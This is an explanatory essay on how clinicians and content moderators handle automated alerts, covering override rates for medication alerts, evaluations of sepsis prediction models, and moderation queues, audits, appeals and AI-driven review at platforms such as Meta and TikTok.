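Researchers usually take override rates from software logs. For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues instead watched prescribers at work on three English cardiology wards, and still saw them override 69% of 199 alerts.

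The 2006 review distinguishes appropriate alerts from useful ones, just as an air traffic alert can be a nuisance without being false. Half of the very severe alerts at the teaching hospital concerned two particular kinds of blood thinner. Taking both can cause bleeding, but doctors also routinely stop one and start the other. The software looked for overlaps across too wide a stretch of time, so it also flagged these switches, and doctors making them learned nothing from the alert.

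### Was the override right?

Pharmacists or doctors judge an override by reviewing the patient's chart against criteria they agreed on beforehand. They have plenty of time and tend to agree with each other, but they know what the prescriber did, so their review is not fully blind.

How often clinicians are right to override a medication alert depends heavily on the type of alert. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarizes a study of 157,483 alerts in which reviewers judged 53% of overrides appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy alerts but 12% for alerts about kidney function. AHRQ PSNet (2019), a US government site on patient safety, reports that clinicians overrode about four in five allergy warnings and that reviewers judged more than 96% of those overrides appropriate. Many allergy records are wrong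 or out of date, and prescribers often know that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* focused on the primary care prescribers who overrode interaction alerts most often. Reviewers checked eight overrides from each of 62 prescribers and judged 68% of the 496 appropriate. Over a quarter of the 158 inappropriate overrides exposed patients to a risk of sharp falls in blood pressure.

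Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own alert software with a commercial product in 2015. Poly and colleagues list results from its intensive care units before and after the change.

| Type of alert | Overridden, 2009–2011 | Overrides judged appropriate | Overridden, 2016–2017 | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% | 94% | 84% | 83% |
| Drug interaction | 56% | 84% | 92% | 82% |
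| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 87% | 57% | 2% | 14% |
| Kidney function | 74% | 27% | 97% | 88% |

The hospital had tuned its old kidney alerts to be as specific as possible, and clinicians who overrode them were usually wrong. After the switch to new software, clinicians overrode nearly every kidney alert and were usually right to. Half of the overrides under the new software were for electrolytes such as potassium, which intensive care patients often need. An administrator who looked only at the override rate would have thought clinicians' judgment was getting worse.

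The alerts about older patients changed in the opposite direction. Clinicians accepted almost all of the new alerts, and the 21 overrides that reviewers examined were mostly mistakes. When an alert is usually worth following, overriding it is more likely to be wrong, so a low override rate doesn't guarantee that the remaining overrides are justified.

Clinicians can also be right about most alerts and still miss many of the important ones. In 2016–2017, they overrode 88.5% of all alerts in these units, and two pharmacists judged 81.6% of 2,448 selected overrides appropriate. If that share held for all overrides, out of every 100 alerts clinicians would have rightly overridden 72, wrongly overridden 16 and accepted 12. Even if every acceptance was correct, they would have acted on only about two-fifths of the alerts that warranted action. The pharmacists chose types of alert with more potential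 for harm, so the true share could be quite different.

The same study looked for harm. After a third of the overrides, the patient never received the drug. In the 1,636 cases where the patient did receive it, reviewers found 56 definite or possible injuries. The rate was 16.5 per 100 after inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 after appropriate ones.

That sixfold difference is good evidence that the pharmacists' judgments were related to the risk of injury, but it rests on only about 14 injuries in the inappropriate group. Reviewers considered four of the 56 injuries definite, and 36 were a change in the heart's electrical timing that can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The rates imply that roughly three-quarters of the injuries followed overrides the pharmacists had judged appropriate. A doctor can be right to give a risky drug when the alternative is worse, even if the drug then harms the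 patient.

Pharmacists at the teaching hospital needed stronger grounds to object to an override. They reviewed overrides as part of their work and recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, and prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations. Both the alerts and the task differed from Boston's. A pharmacist who recommends a change has to persuade a colleague, while a reviewer who marks an override as inappropriate for a study does not. About 2.5% of the reviewed overrides led to an accepted recommendation, which may be closer to the share in which a second look changed anything.

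### Repeated alerts and busy clinicians

Researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, a term that covers at least two explanations. Clinicians may get too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless, or they may respond less to a particular alert as they get used to it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City.

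These clinicians received 326,203 alerts about drug allergies and interactions and accepted fewer than 1% of them. They also received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and typically accepted about one in five. The reminders are more informative about any decline in acceptance, because acceptance of the drug alerts could hardly fall further.

Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower with each additional reminder they received per visit. If the extra reminders caused the drop, clinicians would accept about 7% fewer reminders in a visit with four than in a visit with three, since 4 × 0.7 is 2.8. The median was already 3.2 reminders per visit.

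That calculation may make the reminders look more harmful than they are. Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, and those who see sicker patients get more reminders and have more reasons to postpone some of them. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which doesn't fit the idea of overload.

Clinicians were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the alert for the same patient that year. Acceptance fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. About a third of drug alerts and a quarter of reminders were repeats. Clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode later repeats 99.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% for those who first accepted it.

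An override rate of 99.9% could mean that doctors dismiss alerts out of habit, but it could equally mean that they are repeating a sound earlier decision. The study didn't assess whether overrides were appropriate, so it can't distinguish between the two. If a patient has taken two drugs together for a year without problems, the alert gives the doctor no new information. But the patient's kidneys may have failed since the last prescription, and the alert would look exactly the same. In either case, doctors would have a reason to read an alert that returned only when something relevant had changed.

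Ancker and colleagues detected no effect of workload, measured by patients and visits per year, on how often clinicians accepted alerts. But annual totals partly reflect who works full time, and the study had no measure of time pressure, so it can't show how clinicians respond when they are running late. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) named time pressure as a cause of fatigue and described quickly dismissing alerts that popped up when they had opened a chart for another reason.

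Clinicians also showed little sign of tiring of alerts over time. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders, and acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, for flu vaccination, which more patients would have had elsewhere as the season went on. An earlier study they cite did find a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, for alerts asking doctors to recruit patients into a clinical trial. Doctors may tire sooner of requests for a favor than of alerts about the patient's care, but two studies are too few to tell.

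### Making an alert hard to override

The studies of appropriateness examined only overrides, so they can't be used to count false stops, in which a clinician wrongly accepts an alert and the patient goes without a needed drug. A 2010 randomized trial by Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania shows why that omission matters.

The trial tested a new alert for orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed, and Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter." Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes the alert as a "nearly hard stop". An ordinary alert lets the order through once the prescriber clicks past it, but this one blocked the order by default. To override it, the prescriber had to certify, by a deliberately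 inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new alert or to the hospitals' existing system, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the new-alert group and 20 of 148 (14%) in the existing-system group.

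The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the group with the new alert had gone without treatment they needed. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that withholding it from the other group would be unethical.

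The trial recorded a "desired response" both when a clinician avoided a dangerous combination and when a clinician gave up on an order the patient needed, so its measure of success couldn't detect this problem. The 111 successes may well include the four patients whose treatment was delayed.

At the comparison group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have changed a prescription anyway, so the new alert changed about 85 more, with one known delay for every 21 extra changes. Whether the stop did more good than harm depends on how many of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled and how many had doctors who were ready to watch their blood tests closely. The trial was too small to show how many bleeds the stop prevented.

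The pharmacist's intervention changed far fewer prescriptions, but a pharmacist can hear why a patient needs both drugs. According to Penn Medicine, the two hospitals kept using pharmacists' calls, and about 300 patients a year still received the combination, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. A block that is hard to override suits a rule with almost no exceptions. This interaction is one of the best established in medicine, but there were still enough exceptions to stop a trial within six months.

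### How good are sepsis alerts?

After a sepsis alert, a clinician has to see the patient, consider other explanations, and decide whether to order blood tests and antibiotics. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

The best-known monitor is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which also sells the electronic records the model reads. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

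*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) recounts an outside test, published in 2021, in which the sepsis model performed poorly. Across 38,455 hospitalizations, it detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the hospitalizations it flagged involved sepsis. On a common measure, how often a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, the model got 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside results for this version range from 47% to 83% on the same measure.

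One reason may be that the model's scores partly reflected what doctors already suspected. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they suspect an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model scored 87% overall, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The commentary describes these figures as shares of high-risk patients identified, but they look like the ranking measure, in which case 53% is barely better than guessing. Even an accurate alert is a nuisance if it arrives after the doctor has sent off a blood culture.

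Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which learns from each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For a fair comparison, they set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

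| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Ranking measure | Precision over the whole stay | Precision over the next 4 hours | Typical lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 82% | 13% | 2% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 85% | 26% | 2% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 3.5% | 90% | 25% | 4% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 92% | 20% | 2% | 3.2 hours |

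The new version did better than the old one at every site. The 2021 results correspond to a d′ of about 0.5, and the new results to a d′ of 1.2 to 2.0. Part of that gap comes from the choice of hospitals, because the old version also scored up to 84% on the ranking measure at these four hospitals. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 health care organizations still had the old one.

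MetroHealth had the best ranking score, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. The same base-rate effect lowers precision much more in the million-action example.

The two precision columns cover different time windows. Over a whole stay, between one in eight and one in four flagged patients developed sepsis. For sepsis within four hours, it took 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. The whole-stay figure may suit a watchlist of patients whom somebody checks from time to time, but a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor now needs the four-hour figure. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts but leave precision low.

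The lead times are the most encouraging result. They measure the time from the alert to the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, only in cases the model caught. A clinician who trusted a correct alert would have gained between one and seven hours.

However, the figures leave out some of the earliest cases. The model can't score patients reliably in their first hour unless a blood count is available, which excluded 30% of the visits with sepsis at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining visits means catching about 42% of all visits with sepsis.

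The definition of sepsis is also a problem, because a patient counted as having it only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If everyone overlooked a patient's sepsis, the data would show that patient as not having it, and an alert for them would not count as correct. An alert could also count as correct because it prompted a doctor to order antibiotics. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. But these data can't show the clinicians' own detection rate, since the cases they missed are the hardest to find.

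### Do patients live longer when clinicians respond quickly?

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has the best record of getting clinicians to respond. Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of its 31,591 alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

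Acknowledgments don't reliably show whether a nurse responded to an alert, because the nurse may ignore the pop-up and go straight to the bedside, or dismiss it without looking at anything. The TREWS figure is more informative because clinicians had to say whether they thought the patient had sepsis. They said yes to 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so they weren't confirming every alert, though they could still have been rejecting the wrong ones.

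Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at a community hospital. Most couldn't explain how it differed from the rule-based alert it had replaced, and this didn't bother them. They wanted to check the patient for themselves. "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see," said one emergency doctor.

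The developers held each alert back until the patient showed a sign of organ trouble that a clinician could verify. This gives up some of the warning time that makes prediction attractive, but clinicians don't have to act on a computer prediction alone when a patient looks well. Henry and colleagues think this helped people trust the system. When they asked what would persuade clinicians to act before symptoms appeared, one answer was dismissing an alert and later finding that the patient did have sepsis. Klein and Kahneman thought experts need this kind of feedback, but to provide it, a hospital would have to trace dismissed alerts and tell the clinicians whether those patients had sepsis.

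The strongest claim for TREWS is that, among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when it went unconfirmed for longer, after adjustment for other differences. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives the relative reduction as 18.7%, which implies that about 14.3% of patients died in the prompt group and 17.6% in the other. If promptness caused the whole difference, it saved about one in every 30 patients in the prompt group.

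But the study didn't assign clinicians to answer quickly or slowly, and patients who got a fast answer may have had other advantages. Roy Adams, who worked on the study, says in Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* that the team tried to control for as many factors as possible. The article suggests that one factor might remain, since a small or overwhelmed care team could both answer an alert late and give worse treatment.

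As a made-up example, suppose 22% of sepsis patients die on overstretched wards and 11% die elsewhere, no matter how fast anyone answers an alert. If 30% of the promptly answered patients and 60% of the others were on overstretched wards, the death rates would be 14.3% and 17.6%. That matches the real difference exactly, with no benefit from promptness. Staffing alone probably doesn't double the death rate, so it is unlikely to explain the entire result, but other factors could contribute too.

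The patients may differ as well. Sepsis is easy to confirm in someone with a high fever and an obvious infection, and the doctor will know which antibiotic to give. An elderly patient who is merely confused may have sepsis or several other things, so the doctor investigates before responding to the alert. Treatment comes later, but responding to the alert sooner wouldn't speed it up. Bias can also hide some of the benefit of a prompt response, because staff tend to go first to whoever looks sickest, which would put more deaths in the prompt group. Adjusting for test results and vital signs deals with only part of this, since a doctor at the bedside sees things that nobody records.

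Prompt treatment of sepsis seems to save lives, so prompt attention to a correct alert plausibly does too, though the size of the effect is uncertain. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes the research as a trial that showed reduced mortality. This overstates the evidence, because the research compared clinicians who chose their own response times.

### What newer trials measure

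Few researchers have randomized who gets sepsis alerts, though they can do so without telling clinicians to leave alerts unanswered. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine learning alerts in emergency care, and only three examined patient outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. Those three were the TREWS study, a comparison of a hospital before and after it introduced an alert, and a randomized trial.

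Research on alerts more generally has similar weaknesses. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) assessed 13 randomized trials and 56 before-and-after studies. Only two of the trials concealed which group the next participant would join, and only 12 of the before-and-after studies adjusted for seasonal changes. Without that adjustment, a hospital that introduces an infection alert in March could easily credit the alert for an improvement that came with the end of winter.

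*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed studies of monitors that patients wear on ordinary wards. Of the 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work, and 14 reported positive ones. In some hospitals, nurses turned alarms off or avoided them. Some studies also found that clinicians made poorer decisions when data were noisy and false alarms were frequent. This is more worrying than an increase in ignored alerts because it concerns clinicians' judgment about the patient.

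The randomized sepsis trial, conducted in Thailand, measured how soon patients received antibiotics. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received them within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under usual care. The difference narrowed from 8.3 percentage points at one hour to 5.5 at three, so some patients who received antibiotics sooner because of the alert would have received them within three hours anyway. Because the alert was assigned at random, overstretched teams and difficult diagnoses are much less likely to explain this result than the TREWS result.

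However, treatment speed can't show whether clinicians became better at recognizing sepsis, because a doctor who gave antibiotics to every flagged patient would also treat sepsis quickly. At the precision Wong and colleagues found over a whole hospital stay, that doctor would treat three to seven patients without sepsis for each one who had it.

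## Content moderators working through queues

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. A doctor who gets a sepsis alert can examine the patient, but a moderator usually has only the post, with hundreds more waiting. On most platforms, a post stays up until software or a person removes it.

### How a post reaches a moderator

Software scores posts for how likely they are to break a rule, and users report others. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the software may remove a post if a violation is nearly certain, and it ranks less certain cases for people to review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says in *How technology helps prioritize review* that it also routes cases to reviewers who know the language and the subject. Meta ranks cases by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule,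 rather than by order of arrival.

The moderator sees the post in a standard layout, with slurs and the names of dangerous organizations highlighted. If the post breaks a rule, the moderator picks the rule from a menu, and Meta uses that label to train its software. An auditor may check the decision later, and the user can appeal. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users appeal to the platform for free and then go to an outside dispute body.

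Because software has already dealt with the obvious violations, moderators see mostly doubtful posts. They could therefore make more errors than the software even if their judgment is better. A fair comparison would give both the same posts.

### Seconds per decision

The most specific figures on pace are allegations in lawsuits by former TikTok moderators. WVTF's *Former TikTok moderators sue over emotional toll of extremely disturbing videos* (2022) describes a suit by two contractors, who said they could spend no more than 25 seconds on a video and had to be right more than 80% of the time. In a separate suit, covered by Courthouse News, Candie Frazier alleged the same time limit and said moderators watched three to ten videos at once. A moderator who split 25 seconds evenly would have about eight seconds for each of three videos, or two and a half for each of ten.

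Even a moderator who watched 25-second videos one at a time would get through 1,152 in an eight-hour shift. Facebook's moderators may have had longer for each item. Paul Barrett of New York University reported in 2020 that users and software flagged about three million items a day on Facebook, which then had about 15,000 reviewers. That is 200 items per reviewer per day, or 2.4 minutes per item over an eight-hour shift, though software closed some of the cases and not every reviewer worked every day.

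Moderators also differ greatly in speed. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), an experiment with professional moderators, the fastest averaged 6.58 seconds per post and the slowest 45.03. A single time limit would hardly affect the fastest moderator but would force the slowest to change how they work.

Accuracy targets add to the pressure. TBIJ (2025), a British investigative outlet, interviewed 13 current and former TikTok moderators in Turkey who had strict targets. Casey Newton reported that Facebook contractors in Phoenix could lose their jobs over a handful of errors a week.

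### Agreeing with the auditor

An error in this system usually means that a moderator disagreed with an auditor. The *Young et al v ByteDance Inc et al amended complaint* alleges that moderators had to flag videos exactly as TikTok's own moderators and managers would.

This kind of scoring can reward moderators for guessing what the auditor would decide. Suppose a moderator is 70% sure that a post is satire and should stay up, but knows that the auditor removes 80% of similar posts. Leaving it up is probably right, but removing it is more likely to match the auditor's decision. If the auditor has misread the rule, moderators who learn to copy the mistake will get high scores. Agreement is worth measuring because users benefit when moderators apply a rule consistently, but it can't reveal errors that moderators and auditors share.

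Small audits are also noisy. If an auditor checks 50 decisions a week and the target is 95% agreement, a moderator can have at most two disagreements. Someone whose long-run agreement is 95% would miss the target in 46% of weeks, and someone at 97% would miss it in 19%. A moderator who might lose their job over one bad week has good reason to study the auditor's habits.

Moderators' records may not explain a disputed decision. In one case, two Meta reviewers removed a post that the rules allowed as news reporting. Meta told the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions, that it couldn't explain the mistake because reviewers don't have to record their reasons beyond classifying the violation. A check based on whether reviewers agreed would have missed the mistake, since both made it.

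### How much depends on context?

Most published research on agreement uses students or paid annotators rather than working moderators. In 2016, Björn Ross and colleagues asked people to label German tweets about refugees as hateful or not. Their agreement was between 0.18 and 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Showing people a definition of hate speech did not increase their agreement. Trained moderators with a detailed rulebook should do better, but training doesn't provide facts about a post that are missing from the screen.

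How people judge a comment can depend on what it was replying to. John Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2020) had people label Wikipedia discussion comments with or without the preceding comment, and in one experiment about 5% of the comments got the opposite label when the context was missing. That share is probably higher in a moderation queue, because software sends people the ambiguous posts.

Knowing something about the writer also affects how people judge a post. Maarten Sap and colleagues (2019) found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they had first learned that it was probably in African American English. A moderator who doesn't know how a community talks may mistake a friendly insult for abuse, and having more time to look at the post may not prevent the mistake.

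Meta told the Oversight Board that it preferred reviewers not to infer a user's intent, partly to reduce bias and partly to apply its rules at scale. Under its rules on dangerous organizations, it removed posts whose intent was unclear. This makes decisions quicker and more uniform, but people who write ambiguously about such groups, including some journalists, lose posts that the rules would otherwise allow.

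### What is known about error rates

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that reviewers made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases. In January 2025, Meta estimated that 10–20% of its removals might have been mistakes, but that figure included posts removed by software.

The DSA requires platforms to publish error rates for their automated systems. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected these figures for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard used the same round of reports to calculate how often platforms reversed decisions that users had appealed. The table shows both sets of figures for three platforms. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software catches.

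| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Appealed decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 46.2% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 9.6% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 11.8% |

The platforms can't have measured accuracy in the same way. If YouTube's three figures describe one set of posts, about 1.1% of them broke the rules, and software that never flagged anything would have been 98.9% accurate too. TikTok's figures imply that 96% of the posts it tested broke the rules, so it probably chose mostly posts it already suspected. Snapchat's figures can't all describe one set of posts, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 89%.

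The reports also don't reliably show which decisions people made. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labeled no entries in the EU's database of individual decisions as fully automated. X labeled nearly all its entries as involving no automation, even though it had acted almost instantly.

### Why appeals mislead

TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions it reviewed on appeal, but users appealed only a small share of its decisions. The company decided 15.4 million appeals in that half-year and reported 258.7 million actions taken on its own initiative under its rules. The 7.1 million reversals amount to 2.8% of those actions. TikTok's error rate was about 2.8% if every unappealed removal was right, and 46% if unappealed removals were wrong as often as appealed ones. The comparison is rough because some appeals concern other decisions or earlier months.

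The true rate is probably much nearer the lower figure, because people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. According to Social Media Today, TikTok also said that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", which would leave 2.4% wrong. But if TikTok counts a decision as correct unless an appeal overturns it, the 97.6% figure comes largely from the same evidence.

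A low reversal rate doesn't prove that a platform makes good decisions either. YouTube imposed most of large platforms' 1.65 million suspensions of users for manifestly unfounded complaints, so its 9.6% reversal rate may be low because many appeals had no merit. Or YouTube may be reluctant to admit mistakes, since it judges its own appeals.

Outside bodies are more independent but see an even more selective group of cases. Maynard found that they decided 85.5% of disputes against the platforms in the second half of 2025. Many of those decisions may have involved no judgment about a post. Of the roughly 10,300 decisions covered by Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) for the year to March 2026, 72% went to the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. When the centre could examine the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions.

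The centre also hears complaints about posts that platforms left up, which are otherwise hard to study because nobody appeals when their post stays up. It disagreed with the platform in 63% of these cases, compared with 52% of removals. About two-thirds of the complaints it examined about these posts concerned hate speech, and users and organizations chose which posts to bring, so the true miss rate could be far lower. The centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision. Its reviewers had more time than moderators do, but they also judged different posts from those in an ordinary queue, so the disagreements can't be attributed to haste.

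### Showing moderators an explanation

Software can also show moderators why a post might break the rules. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, professional moderators were on average 1.34 seconds faster per post with structured explanations, which tagged the relevant parts of the post. That saves about 22 minutes over 1,000 posts. Generic explanations made no significant difference to the speed of 52% of moderators. The researchers didn't expect explanations to make such experienced moderators more accurate, and they note that accuracy is hard to measure when platforms treat these moderators' own decisions as the correct answers.

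*BiasX* (2023) tested whether explaining a post's implied prejudice could help people spot subtle toxicity. On the hardest toxic posts, participants were right 64.1% of the time with explanations written by experts and 56.4% with explanations from a language model, only 60% of which were correct. In one example, the model misled participants by explaining a toxic statement as harmless. Yet 77.1% of those who saw the model's explanations said they had become more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78.1% of those who saw the experts'. Moderators' opinions of a tool are therefore a poor measure of whether its advice is good.

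The language model was an early one, and a current model would presumably make fewer mistakes. Automation bias would still be a risk with the mistakes that remained, particularly for someone with 25 seconds per post.

### The Christchurch livestream

On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook described its response in two statements, *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) and *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen).

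| Minutes after the broadcast began | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The broadcast begins. Facebook's software does not flag it. |
| 17 | The broadcast ends. Fewer than 200 people have watched it live, and none has reported it. |
| 29 | A user reports the video for the first time. |
| Time not given | New Zealand police contact Facebook, which removes the video within minutes. It has had about 4,000 views. |

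No moderator had a chance to stop the live broadcast, because nobody flagged it while it was running. The first report came after it ended. Facebook gave priority to reports about live videos, but it prioritized reports about recently ended ones only if the user reported a suicide risk. This user had chosen another category, so the report went through a slower procedure. The ranking system delayed the video's review, even though almost anyone who watched it would have known it had to come down.

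Guy Rosen, then a vice president at Facebook, said the software had too few examples of such attacks to learn from, and that if it flagged thousands of harmless video game streams, reviewers might miss a real attack among them. His concern is more convincing as a point about attention than about workload. Reviewers might have gone months without seeing a real attack, and people who search for very rare targets tend to stop looking too soon. The workload itself would have been manageable. If Facebook had two million broadcasts a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, checking those 2,000 flags for a minute each would have taken 33 hours, a small part of what 15,000 reviewers could do in a day.

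Rosen also rejected a broadcast delay, like those some television stations use, because it would slow users' reports. A delay would help only if software or a person checked the video before viewers saw it, and here the software had detected nothing.

Once Facebook had identified the video, software blocked most copies at upload. In the first 24 hours it stopped more than 1.2 million this way, and Facebook removed about 300,000 more, a fifth of the total, after people had posted them. Users had edited the video or filmed it off other screens, which produced over 800 visually distinct versions, so Facebook also began matching the soundtrack.

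### Do legal deadlines cause wrongful removals?

A 2021 EU regulation gives platforms one hour to remove terrorist content after a national authority orders them to. This deadline wouldn't have made Facebook act sooner on the Christchurch video, because the hour starts when the order arrives and Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police. The rule also leaves little for a moderator to judge, because the authority has already decided that the content is terrorist. Such orders are also rare. The European Commission counted at least 349 by the end of 2023, while platforms make hundreds of millions of moderation decisions each year.

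Deadlines that start with a user's complaint are more likely to distort judgment, because the platform has to decide whether the complaint is right. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, in full force from 2018 until the DSA largely replaced it, gave large platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal posts and usually a week for other illegal ones. The law allowed fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures but set no penalty for removing legal posts.

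A platform that wants to minimize its own costs should remove a post when the chance that it is illegal exceeds:

F / (F + M)

If removing a legal post hurts the platform as much as leaving an illegal one up, the platform removes posts that are more likely illegal than not. If leaving an illegal post up is nine times worse for the platform, it removes anything with more than a 10% chance of being illegal. With more time, a moderator could often find out that a doubtful post was legal. A short deadline prevents this, so more legal posts stay above the 10% threshold and are removed.

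France's Constitutional Council relied on similar reasoning in 2020 when it struck down most of a law with 24-hour and one-hour deadlines. It held that the short deadlines and heavy penalties would encourage platforms to remove legal posts.

The argument that the German law leads platforms to remove legal posts is stronger than the evidence for it. In the first half of 2018, Facebook removed 21% of the items that people reported under the law, YouTube 27% and Twitter 11%. The platforms weren't removing everything people reported, but these rates don't show how many of the removed posts were legal.

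In 2024, a think tank called The Future of Free Speech had lawyers examine comments that had disappeared from Facebook and YouTube pages in Germany, France and Sweden. Between 87.5% and 99.7% were legal. These figures are weak evidence against deadlines, because platforms ban many kinds of legal speech and page owners can delete comments too. Even in Sweden, which had no law like Germany's, about 95% of the deleted comments were legal.

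In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions enforced their own terms rather than the law, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This somewhat understates the legal share, because LinkedIn and Pinterest count posts that break both the law and their terms as violations of their terms. A good test of deadlines would ask lawyers to judge posts removed before and after a deadline took effect, without telling them which were which.

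### What AI leaves for people

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would move much of its enforcement to more advanced AI and rely less on outside contractors. It said that in early tests, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The AI also caught an account takeover by combining signs that would each have looked harmless to a reviewer: a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile.

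By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests at Meta that would have gone to people, according to a Financial Times report summarized in ifeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Human review could fall by more than 90% for some types of content. Hutchinson (2026) makes a much stronger claim in the headline *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, which applies the figure to staff rather than to the review of some types of content.

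Meta's average results are less impressive than its best example. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a company statement that its AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. If reviewers were wrong 10% of the time, the AI would be wrong 8.7% of the time. Employees told the Guardian that the AI often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's account of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta and the employees could both be right, since the AI could make fewer mistakes on average while making worse decisions in some languages, and corrections could still be slower.

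Drecksler (2026) reports in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024. Software removed 94.1% of the 104 million uploads that TikTok took down, without human review. The other six million or so are about 13 per moderator per working day, so removals must be a small part of what moderators do. They also review posts that turn out to be harmless and at least some appeals.

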